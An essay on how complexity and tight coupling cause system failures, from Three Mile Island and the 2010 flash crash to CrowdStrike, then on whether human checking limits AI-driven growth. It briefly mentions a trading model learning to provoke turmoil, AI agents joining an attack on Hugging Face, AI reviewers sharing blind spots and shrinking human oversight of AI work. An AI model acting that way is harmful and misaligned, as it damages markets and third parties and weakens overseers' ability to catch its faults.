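In 2008 lenders knew little about their collateral, and many of their loans came due the next morning. One crisis can't show which did more harm. The sociologist Charles Perrow found a similar mixture of confusion and speed in nuclear plants, chemical works and aircraft. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that a system whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled will eventually have an accident that no amount of care could prevent.

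### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory after an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open, cooling water escaped, and emergency pumps started up to replace it. But while pressure fell in the reactor core, it rose in a tank called the pressuriser, and the operators concluded that the system had too much water. They had learned not to let the pressuriser fill completely, so they cut back the pumps, and over half the core melted. Perrow writes in his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* that the rest might have melted too if somebody who arrived about two hours later hadn't seen what was wrong.

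Four things had failed, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Perrow calls this a system accident, in which small failures combine in a way nobody expected and tight coupling leaves no time to work out what is happening. He contrasts nuclear plants with dams, which are tightly coupled but fail in ways people can follow, and with universities, where people interact in unexpected ways but can find a substitute for an absent teacher.

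In 1977 operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake after the same kind of valve failed, but their reactor was running at only about 9 per cent of capacity and wasn't damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote a memo about it, which colleagues were still passing around when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, doesn't blame this on carelessness, because power companies sent the regulator about 2,000 reports of significant events a year and only hindsight showed which ones mattered. Still, the accident seems preventable, since the memo described exactly the mistake that the operators went on to make, and the manufacturer quickly sent it to every plant afterwards.

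The plant was inscrutable to people who had only minutes to understand it, but investigators could explain the accident later. Whether people can understand a system well enough can therefore depend on how fast it fails.

Perrow wanted societies to abandon or redesign the most dangerous of these systems, but he acknowledged that tight coupling often saves money. A chemical plant, for example, may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one. American power companies scaled up a compact naval reactor, while Canada's reactors were reportedly more forgiving but far less efficient.

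He also thought system accidents were rare, and his theory leaves out many of the worst disasters of its time. He attributed the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters to large, avoidable mistakes. In *The meltdown was not an accident* (2010), he argued that the financial crisis didn't fit his theory either, because key people knew the risks they were taking.

### Organisations that rarely fail

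Other researchers studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, describe American aircraft carriers, where planes take off and land on a short, moving deck among fuel and live bombs. The ships work well even though the operation is too complex for any one person to know every task, and nearly the whole crew changes about every forty months. Everyone is constantly training or teaching someone else. Even the most junior sailor on deck must stop flights if he sees a danger, and nobody punishes him if he is wrong. The crew also keep some equipment simple, such as the grease pencils they use to mark up radar data.

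A carrier is like the pencil trade in that its crew collectively understand it. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, quote other research from the same project, which found that people in such organisations know "almost everything technical about what they are doing". They add that carriers are less tightly coupled than they look, since in peacetime a plane can usually wait or land elsewhere, and that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate. Carriers therefore show that a large group can safely run an understandable system, but they are little evidence about systems that nobody understands.

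Perrow's evidence has problems too. He put nuclear weapons and aircraft in his most dangerous class and most manufacturing in the safest. But Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident and airliners seldom crash, while refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow admitted that he might have judged how tightly coupled some systems were partly from how often they failed, which would make the argument circular. He could reply that he called system accidents inevitable, not frequent, but that makes his theory very hard to test.

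Leveson and colleagues also think he considered too few remedies. He was right that an extra safety device adds complexity. In 1966 a piece of zirconium added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, partly melting the core. But engineers can also replace a hazardous material with a safe one, or loosen the coupling. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake in time. Dulac and colleagues say that simpler, looser designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, though often less efficiently. They don't estimate how much efficiency is lost, which we would need to know to judge the effect on growth.

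Dulac and colleagues use the space shuttle as an example of how much people are willing to leave unexplained. It had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, and NASA had issued over 3,000 waivers that let it fly with problems unresolved. They think most high-risk systems would have to shut down if people insisted on resolving every uncertainty.

### Separating the two causes

A simple formula helps to separate the effects of inscrutability and coupling. Suppose a system has *f* initial failures a year, each failure sets off *R* others on average, and every failure takes *h* hours to repair at a cost of *c* an hour. If *R* is below 1, the expected yearly loss is

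*fhc* / (1 − *R*).

Tighter coupling raises *R*. An increase from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the loss five times as large, because each initial failure leads to ten failures in all instead of two. If *R* reaches 1, a failure can spread until nearly everything has failed. Inscrutability can raise *f*, because faults go unnoticed, and *h*, because repairers can't find the cause. It can also raise *R* if confused people step in too late. In August 2003 an alarm program at an Ohio power company stopped working without alerting anyone, and the operators didn't realise that their lines were failing. Nearly two hours after the program stopped, a cascade cut off power to about 50 million people.

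Real examples of the four combinations show how the two causes work separately and together.

| | Loosely coupled | Tightly coupled |
|---|---|---|
| **Legible** | Air traffic control | CrowdStrike's security software, July 2024 |
| **Inscrutable** | Thalidomide | American share and futures markets, 6 May 2010 |

In September 2014 a contractor set fire to an air traffic control centre near Chicago. The fire led airlines to cancel about 2,000 flights that day, but no planes collided. The system was coupled loosely enough that controllers at neighbouring centres could take over the airspace, which limited the damage.

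Uniformity, meaning that many people or machines depend on the same thing, can cause widespread harm even in a loosely coupled system, where failures don't spread. Doctors in dozens of countries prescribed thalidomide from the late 1950s for sleeplessness and morning sickness without knowing how it worked, and it injured more than 10,000 babies. One baby's injury could not cause another's, but many people took the drug for several years before doctors connected it to the injuries. Inscrutability contributed, since nobody could have predicted the injuries from the drug's mechanism, and researchers identified the main protein it acts on only in 2010. But better testing could have revealed the danger even without an explanation of how the drug worked.

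### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 in New York, a large investor began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, or about $4.1 billion of futures on the S&P 500 share index, to protect its existing investments. It used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, although WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* notes that it could have had a person manage the sale.

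High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon sold them again, often to one another. In one period of 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading counted as volume, so the program could sell faster. If other trading is *V* contracts a minute and each contract the program sells leads to *k* trades in total, volume settles at

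*V* / (1 − 0.09*k*).

Volume nearly doubles when *k* is 5 and rises tenfold when *k* is 10. Above about 11, volume keeps growing until the program has nothing left to sell. The real market didn't follow the formula this neatly, but the formula shows how a rule that looks harmless can amplify its own effects by responding to other people's reactions to it.

By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and offers to buy had fallen to less than 1 per cent of that morning's level. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

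Many individual shares kept falling, because the pause didn't apply to them. The SEC, which regulates American share trading, reported more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60 per cent away from their values moments earlier, some at a penny or less and others at $100,000. Some of these trades used stub quotes, extreme prices that dealers post only because they must quote something. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Can High-Frequency Trading Drive the Stock Market Off a Cliff?* puts the fall in share indices at 9 per cent and the loss of value at more than $1 trillion. Most prices had recovered by about 3:08, and the main indices closed about 3 per cent down.

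The lasting losses were much smaller than $1 trillion. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that investors traded about $56 billion of shares between 2:40 and 3:00, over 98 per cent of them within 10 per cent of their earlier prices. Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades but let sales at half price stand.

### What the investigators disagreed about

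The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published their findings nearly five months later. They identified the large sale as the trigger and described how automated trading spread the shock. Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, objected that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9 per cent of volume during the sale. But those figures don't rule out the program as a cause of the crash, because it was designed to keep its share near 9 per cent, and any extra trading it set off would have made that share smaller.

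*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used confidential records that identified every account in the E-mini market. High-frequency traders did not change how they responded to prices during the crash. Together with slower traders of a similar kind, they never held a net position of more than about 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 for long. An earlier version of the paper concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. The regulators had relied partly on the first version, and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC, so the paper is not fully independent support for the official account.

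Because the traders behaved as they had on previous days, someone with everybody's records might have foreseen that they couldn't handle so large a sale, but nobody was watching the records that way. The market was therefore opaque partly because its data was secret and scattered, and partly because it was hard to predict how thousands of programs would interact.

People kept proposing other explanations for the flash crash. The data company Nanex claimed that none of the large seller's orders demanded an immediate sale, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of them did. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large orders he meant to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing. How much his orders contributed to the crash remains disputed. Almost six years after the crash, WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash*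 concluded that nobody knew exactly what had happened.

Even so, tight coupling probably deserves more blame than inscrutability. The program that started the sale followed a rule anyone can understand, and a five-second pause seems to have halted the fall before anyone could explain it. Buyers might have returned without the pause, so this isn't proof. But like the pause, the remedies listed in The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* don't make the market easier to understand. They are halts in trading of individual shares, common rules for cancelling trades and an end to stub quotes.

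Trading halts can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015 there were nearly 1,300 halts in 471 shares and funds, according to the SEC's staff. Traders who couldn't buy or sell some of the shares in a fund struggled to work out what the fund was worth, and some funds fell much further than their holdings did.

### What automated trading saves

Automation saves traders money on ordinary days, and this has to be weighed against the flash crash. Much of the cost of trading is the spread, the gap between the prices at which people can buy and sell. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began to update its quotes automatically, which made computer trading easier. It introduced the change for different shares at different times, which allowed Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) to separate the effect of automation from everything else happening in the market. They found that automation narrowed spreads,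 mainly for large companies. A saving of 0.01 per cent on $10 trillion of trading would be worth $1 billion.

The fastest traders also raise the cost of trading for others, by trading at an outdated price a few millionths of a second before whoever posted it can change it. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill studied these races in London and estimated that eliminating them would reduce the cost of trading by about 17 per cent. So a market could give up some speed and keep most of the benefits of automation, for example by collecting orders and matching them in batches many times a second.

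These savings came from automation rather than from accepting inscrutability. The 2003 study doesn't distinguish programs their developers could explain from those they couldn't, and many trading rules of the time were fairly simple. It shows that tightly coupled markets can be cheap to use, but not that they have to be hard to understand.

### A fault that everyone could understand

The CrowdStrike outage was much less mysterious and caused far more lasting disruption. CrowdStrike is an American company whose program, Falcon, looks for signs of hacking. Falcon runs in the kernel, the innermost part of Windows, so a crash in Falcon can crash the whole computer. Just after 4 a.m. universal time on 19 July 2024, the company sent its customers a small file describing a new kind of suspicious activity. The file led Falcon to look at 21 pieces of information, but Falcon's own code had supplied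 only 20. Falcon tried to read a twenty-first from a part of memory it shouldn't have used, and Windows crashed.

Earlier files had also allowed for 21 items but accepted any value for the last one, so Falcon had never needed to read it. Because of a flaw, the company's checking program approved the new file. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, according to Microsoft, it had disabled about 8.5 million computers. These were less than 1 per cent of those running Windows, but many were at airlines, hospitals and banks. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

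The fault was easy to understand. A programmer could explain it in a sentence, and CrowdStrike published a full account within three weeks. The damage was widespread because the company sent the same file to all the computers at nearly the same time. If it had sent the file to 1 per cent of them first and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main program in stages, and afterwards it did the same with these files.

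Speed had a purpose, though, because hackers may attack thousands of companies within hours, and a customer that receives a file a day late goes without protection for that day. A delay of an hour would have prevented most of the crashes and given hackers little extra time. The looser arrangement seems to have little downside here, but that is easier to see in hindsight.

### How long recovery takes

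CrowdStrike found its mistake quickly, but customers took much longer to recover. On many computers, someone had to start Windows in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. It took about ten days for roughly 99 per cent of the usual number of Windows computers running Falcon to come back online. Delta Air Lines cancelled some 7,000 flights over five days. It recovered from the fault more slowly than its main rivals did, partly because it had trouble restoring the system that assigns its crews.

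In the flash crash, prices recovered within half an hour, but explaining what happened took months, and people still dispute the explanation. The SEC found that every exchange stored its data in its own way, so just assembling the records was a large job. Power can also return long before a blackout is explained. Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their electricity on 28 April 2025, and engineers had restored the Spanish grid by early the next morning. European experts published their first full account of the facts in October.

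A lack of understanding therefore delays recovery mainly when people must diagnose a fault before they can repair it. At Three Mile Island, the operators had to know that water was escaping before they could save the core. By contrast, engineers can restart a grid in a planned order, and a company can go back to last week's software, without knowing what caused the failure, though they risk a repeat of it. *Civilization and the Complexity Trap*, by the biologist Pabo, gives a more extreme case of slow repair. Lehman Brothers' financial ties were so complex that courts were still settling some disputes in 2018, ten years after its bankruptcy. Nobody could restart Lehman, because creditors had to establish who owed what to whom.

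People may also lose the skills they need to recover from failures. The blog Macroresilience argues that automation removes small failures that operators would have learned from, and leaves them to deal with rare, large ones in a system they no longer understand, when they are too out of practice to return safely to manual control. Air France Flight 447 fits this. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the plane into a stall that they didn't recognise. All 228 people on board died. But the blog also predicts that the ordinary performance of such systems will eventually get worse, and aviation is evidence against that, because flying became much safer over the decades in which airlines automated it.

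### Hidden fragility and the robustness of living things

The physicist James Crutchfield argues in *The Hidden Fragility of Complex Systems* (Crutchfield, 2020) that complex systems become fragile however well people design their parts. He says that parts which work together for a long time start to vary together. New patterns form across the whole system, and people or other parts come to rely on them. The modules are then no longer independent, even though they still look separate in the plans. Engineers who examine one module at a time won't find the fragility, because it lies in the new patterns.

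One of his examples is portfolio insurance, which many American investors used before the crash of October 1987. To limit losses, their programs sold share futures whenever prices fell. This made sense for one investor, but when many did it, each sale lowered prices and caused more sales, and the market fell by more than a fifth in a day.

Crutchfield adds that in some systems small disturbances grow exponentially. If a measurement is off by one part in a million and the error doubles at every step, after 20 steps the error is as large as the quantity being measured. People then can't forecast far ahead even if they know all the rules. But he expects warning signs before some failures, because a system tends to fluctuate more when its behaviour is about to change.

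He calls hidden fragility inevitable but doesn't show that it is. He concedes that greater structure leads to greater fragility only under certain technical conditions, and he doesn't show that power grids or markets meet them. His examples are also all failures. Testing the claim would require counting the complex systems that gained structure and kept working.

Opaque systems can be robust. Nobody fully understands a yeast cell, but when researchers deleted its roughly 6,000 genes one at a time, the cell survived more than 80 per cent of the deletions, at least in the laboratory. Markets are similar. About a fifth of new American businesses close within a year, and the economy carries on without anyone having planned for the closures.

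But yeast also has many pairs of genes where it can survive losing either one but not both, much as the operators at Three Mile Island could have coped with any single failure but not the combination. Carlson and Doyle called such systems "robust, yet fragile", because they withstand the disturbances that shaped them but may be very sensitive to new ones. Selection has been removing fragile variants of yeast for hundreds of millions of years, and markets have survived partly because bankrupt firms disappear. A new opaque system hasn't been through this selection, and if everyone adopts the same one, no other variant can take over when it fails. The analogy with living things therefore supports variety more than it supports inscrutability.

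### When many traders use similar AI

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that financial firms using similar AI models or data might take similar positions and then all sell at once in a crisis. It also said that a trading model might learn that turmoil is profitable and act in ways that make it more likely.

Even a weak tendency to act alike makes a large difference. Suppose *N* traders place orders that each vary by *σ* around zero, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two of them. The average order then varies by

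*σ* √[1/*N* + *ρ*(1 − 1/*N*)].

With 1,000 independent traders this is about 0.03*σ*, because most purchases and sales cancel out. With a correlation of only 0.1 it is about 0.32*σ*, ten times as much, and adding more traders barely reduces it.

This formula does not depend on whether people understand the traders' models. A thousand copies of a simple rule would be just as dangerous, as happened with portfolio insurance. Inscrutability matters because it makes the correlation harder to foresee. Two firms may buy models from different suppliers without knowing that the models learned from much the same data. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46 per cent of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34 per cent said they fully understood it. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together authorities from the largest economies,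 reported in October 2025 that efforts to monitor AI use in finance were still at an early stage and lacked data.

Some evidence points the other way. In 2025, Hansen and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists, repeated a classic experiment on herding with language models in place of people. Each trader received a private hint about what an asset was worth and could see what earlier traders had done. The models relied more on their own hints and copied others less than people had, which might mean fewer bubbles. But they could be led to follow the herd when the researchers explicitly told them to maximise profit. The experiment also gave each trader a separate hint, whereas in a real market thousands of copies of one model might read the same news and draw the same conclusion without copying anybody.

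AI systems can also act together outside markets, as when hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

Supervisors can check whether different firms' models behave alike without understanding how they work. They could give the models the same imaginary crisis and count how many would sell. In January 2026 the British parliament's Treasury Committee called for stress tests aimed at AI. But such tests cover only the crises that supervisors think of. For any other crisis, supervisors would need to understand the models well enough to predict what they would do.

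## Human checking as a limit on growth from AI

Understanding an AI model takes time, and so does understanding what it produces. Machines already produce some kinds of work much faster than people can read it. If AI comes to do most of an economy's work, people who insist on following all of it will slow everything to the speed at which they can read. This is a better argument that growth requires inscrutability than the examples of pencils and prices, because it holds even if a person with enough time could understand every result. Work that nobody has had time to read is unexamined and may not be inscrutable, but until somebody reads it, nobody can predict its faults from how it works.

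### Half a point a year or 30 per cent

Forecasts of how much growth AI could bring differ enormously. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider whether growth could become about ten times faster. They call growth explosive if total world output (not output per person) in a year is more than 30 per cent above its highest earlier level. At 30 per cent a year, output doubles every 2.6 years.

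Their main argument starts from the fact that an economy can build more machines by investing but can't manufacture workers. If AI could do people's jobs, it could. In their model output is

*Y* = *AK*^*β*,

where *K* now includes AI workers, *A* is the level of technology and *β* measures how strongly output responds to *K*. Some investment also goes into research, which raises *A*. Growth keeps accelerating if *β* + *r* > 1, where *r* measures how strongly technology responds to research spending. Erdil and Besiroglu take *r* to be about 0.32, from American data, so *β* needs to be only a little above 0.68. If *β* were 1, doubling every input would eventually raise output two and a half times.

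They also show that growth could be explosive without any improvement in technology, if AI workers cost little enough. The condition is

*c* ≤ *v*^(10/7) × $150,000,

where *c* is the cost of building an AI system that does one person's work and *v* is the share of output that people save. From chip prices and a rough estimate of how much computing a human brain does, they put *c* at about $15,000, so saving 20 per cent of output would be enough. But if the true cost were ten times higher, people would have to save everything they produced. A third argument is that automating many tasks within a few years would sharply raise output, perhaps only for a while. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth this century at "about even" and warn against being confident in that figure.

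Cowen expects much less. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in January 2025, he estimated that AI would add about half a percentage point to annual growth. He thinks large parts of the economy, such as government, health care and education, will adopt AI slowly. He also thinks that as AI removes some obstacles to growth, the remaining ones will matter more. Adding half a point to 2 per cent growth would cut the time output takes to double from 35 years to 28.

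The models of explosive growth are based on the assumption that AI can replace people in most or all tasks. A rule that a person must understand every result would make that assumption false, because it would reserve one task for people no matter how good the machines became.

### The arithmetic of a human share

Suppose people must do a share *h* of a job, counted in hours of the original work, and machines do the rest *s* times as fast. The whole job speeds up by a factor of

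1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, and use it for programs that can run only partly in parallel.

| People's share of the work | Machines 10 times as fast | Machines 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 2% | 8.5 | 34 | 50 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If people do 20 per cent of the work and machines do the rest 100 times as fast as people could, even faster machines would barely speed up the job. Cutting the human share to 2 per cent would make the job seven times faster with the same machines.

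The formula assumes that people can change jobs. Suppose a team has 80 writers and 20 reviewers, and AI takes over the writing. The team can review five times as much work if all 80 writers become reviewers, but only one and a half times as much if ten can.

A one-time gain in productivity raises growth only temporarily. If the whole economy became 4.8 times as productive over twenty years, growth would be roughly 8 percentage points higher during those years and then return to normal. A 34-fold gain would add roughly 20 points. For growth to reach 30 per cent and stay there, the faster work would have to include research that keeps improving the machines. Cowen's extra half a point of growth a year, kept up for forty years, would raise output by only 22 per cent. With machines 100 times as fast, the formula gives that result if people still do about 82 per cent of the work.

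People also do much that isn't checking, such as deciding what they want, negotiating with one another and laying bricks. If the human share is 20 per cent and half of that is checking, giving up all checking raises the speed-up from 4.8 to 9.2. If only a tenth of it is checking, the speed-up rises to just 5.3. The case for accepting work that nobody understands therefore depends on how much of the bottleneck is people trying to understand things.

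### More code, few more releases

Programmers took up AI early, so some of the first measurements of this bottleneck come from software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. Developers who used every generation of tools wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and recorded 2.8 times as many commits (bundles of related changes), but they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases.

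Demirer and colleagues explain this with the idea behind Kremer's O-ring theory, that the weakest stage limits the whole product. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next is 0.25, which means that more of one can hardly make up for a lack of the other. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output is

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

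where *X* is the code that arrives and *H* the human effort that goes into finishing it, both starting at 1. If *X* rises to 2.8, output rises by 24 per cent. If *X* became infinite, output would rise by 26 per cent.

The number of releases is a crude measure, because a team that publishes every month may put more into each release. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the three months after release has not grown in any of the four. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find the good ones. Neither problem would go away if programmers stopped reading their code.

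Code review is a more direct example, since a reviewer's job is to understand a change before it goes into a program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI, measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that the company has accepted. By April 2026, each active developer was proposing 2.09 times as many changes as before the target. The total number of proposed changes was 3.1 times as high, but the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as high.

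The company kept up by leaving more of the reviewing to AI. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 per cent to 68, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 per cent to 84. The share that people commented on also fell, from 39 per cent to about 21, although some people who approved a change without commenting may have read it carefully.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much insisting on human review would have slowed growth in the number of changes. If the shares apply to the same months as the totals, people commented on about 1.7 times as many changes as before (3.1 × 21/39). If the company had kept the commented share from falling, and reviewers could not have done more, the number of changes would have grown about 1.7-fold instead of 3.1-fold. The number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32/11).

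Code quality didn't obviously suffer. The share of changes that developers reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes weren't especially likely to lead to bug fixes in the following two weeks. He and colleagues point out that these measures miss faults that appear later and code that becomes harder to maintain. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending. Their cautious estimate is that AI itself multiplied a developer's output by 1.46.

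AI developers also seem to be reviewing less of their code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. But among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. The paper proposes auditing whether people still understand the research that AI does for them.

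### Eleven days to translate Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code and has over 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, which requires programmers to release memory by hand, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes. Rust automatically rules out many of these mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude at once to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. He thinks three engineers would have needed about a year, or roughly a hundred times as much human labour, not counting the work that came afterwards.

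The change added about a million lines, far too many for anyone to review closely in that time. Sumner had one copy of Claude write each piece and at least two others look for faults in it. The reviewing copies saw the new code but not the writer's reasoning, so they were less likely to be persuaded by it. The finished program then had to pass Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the writing took about two days. Most of the remaining time therefore went on making the program work.

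Some mistakes still got through. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the translation but not after, and says his team has fixed them all. One kind came from instructions that look the same in both languages but behave differently. In Zig, a necessary step placed inside a check called an assertion always runs. Rust removes the similar instruction from the version that users receive, along with the step inside it.

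Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so he has reason to present the project favourably. But the result is real. The programmer Willison (2026) found the Rust version of Bun running inside the copy of Anthropic's coding tool on his own computer.

Bun was also an ideal case because people had spent five years writing the program and its tests, which gave Claude an exact standard to meet from the start. A company that wants something new has to work out such a standard first, which is often most of the job. Sumner also had Claude follow the old code closely, rather than give up legibility to go faster, so that his team could keep maintaining the program.

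### Who pays for unchecked work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) develop a general theory of this problem in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that is roughly as capable as people at most tasks.) They argue that once machines can do most work, growth depends on how much of that work people can verify. Automating a task keeps getting cheaper as the price of computing falls, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because people have limited time and must sometimes wait years to see how a decision turns out.

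Catalini and colleagues sort work by the cost of automating it and the cost of verifying the result. Where both are low, firms can safely automate. They suggest that people took up chatbots and image generators first because anyone can judge a picture or a short answer in seconds. Work that is cheap to automate but expensive to verify is a problem, because a firm may profit from using it unchecked.

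A firm can profit from skipping a check even when society as a whole would be better off with it. Suppose a piece of AI work is worth 10 to a firm and checking it costs 5. Without a check, there is a 2 per cent chance of a fault that does 400 of damage, of which the firm pays 50 and other people pay the rest. The firm expects to gain 9 if it skips the check and 5 if it pays for it, so it skips the check. For society, the work is worth 2 on average unchecked and 5 checked. If the law made the firm pay for all the damage, the firm would check.

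AI can also do the checking, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the two systems may share blind spots. If a model makes a serious mistake in 10 per cent of its work and an independent checker misses a tenth of those mistakes, 1 per cent of the work contains an undetected mistake. If the checker cannot detect half of the mistakes because it learned from the same data, and misses a tenth of the others, 5.5 per cent of the work does. Sumner's reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the code, which made Bun's older tests especially valuable.

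The supply of human checkers may also shrink. People learn to judge work partly by doing the routine parts of it when they are young, and firms automate those parts first. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect fewer juniors to become experts, just when experts are most useful.

Their argument is theoretical, and the claim that the gap must keep widening depends on how quickly verification improves. They still think people should check AI's work, and they want firms to treat checking as part of production and governments to make firms liable for the damage that unchecked AI causes.

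### Competitors who skip the checks

Competition may prevent a firm from checking everything, even if it wants to. Suppose two firms have the same machines, which work 100 times as fast as people, but one firm keeps people on 20 per cent of the work and the other on 2 per cent. The second firm gets seven times as much done with the same staff. It can therefore charge less, and the first firm must reduce its human checking too or shrink.

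Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this argument from firms to whole societies. They argue that companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. That need weakens as AI takes over these roles. Organisations that keep people involved to keep control become slower than their rivals and lose out to them, and laws and culture adapt to the winners. They fear that people could lose most of their influence and control this way, even in a stable, fast-growing economy where no AI rebels.

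This would force firms to use systems they don't understand in order to compete, but the comparison of the two firms leaves out their customers. A hospital may pay more for software whose makers can explain its failures, and an insurer may charge the careless firm more. In the app marketplaces, producing more software did not bring more use. The company that He and colleagues studied cut back on human review after its own management set a target, so it isn't clear that rivals forced it to. Competition probably encourages careless work most where buyers can't tell it from careful work until much later, as with the mortgage securities of 2007.

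### Proofs that a computer can check

Checking a result often takes less work than understanding it, a difference left out of the argument so far. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 takes a while by hand, but multiplying 89 by 97 to confirm the answer takes only a minute.

Mathematicians can now do something similar for long proofs. They write a proof in the programming language Lean as a series of steps that follow explicit rules, and a computer checks each step. People still have to read the definitions and the statement of the theorem to make sure it is the one they care about, but that may mean reading one page instead of several hundred.

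On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced when given about 4,000 problems. Each result took, on average, about as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours. If one expert spent a 40-hour week checking each manuscript, checking all 722 would take nearly 14 years without holidays. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 per cent of the main results come with Lean versions. It adds that a Lean proof can't show whether a result is new or important.

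OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Experts had found a sign error that ruined the argument in one, and the other two relied on that argument. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports, but he worries about the majority that have no Lean proof. Somebody has to check those by reading the argument, and the writing is uneven. Another mathematician, Melissa Lee, said that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems.

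The proof that Lean checks can also differ from the one people read. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* gives the company's figures of about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 to formalise and verify it. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* says Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the theorem is probably true, but mathematicians who read the paper to learn why may be following an argument that no computer has checked.

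A Lean proof is enough for someone who only wants to use a theorem. Mathematicians usually want more, because they reuse the ideas in one proof to find the next. OpenAI consulted a committee at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which advises on AI in mathematics, before releasing 722 AI-written manuscripts. According to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026), the committee wants companies to pay for work on understanding such results, and asks them to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. OpenAI has promised money for workshops and conferences, which suggests that it also expects understanding to take people's time.

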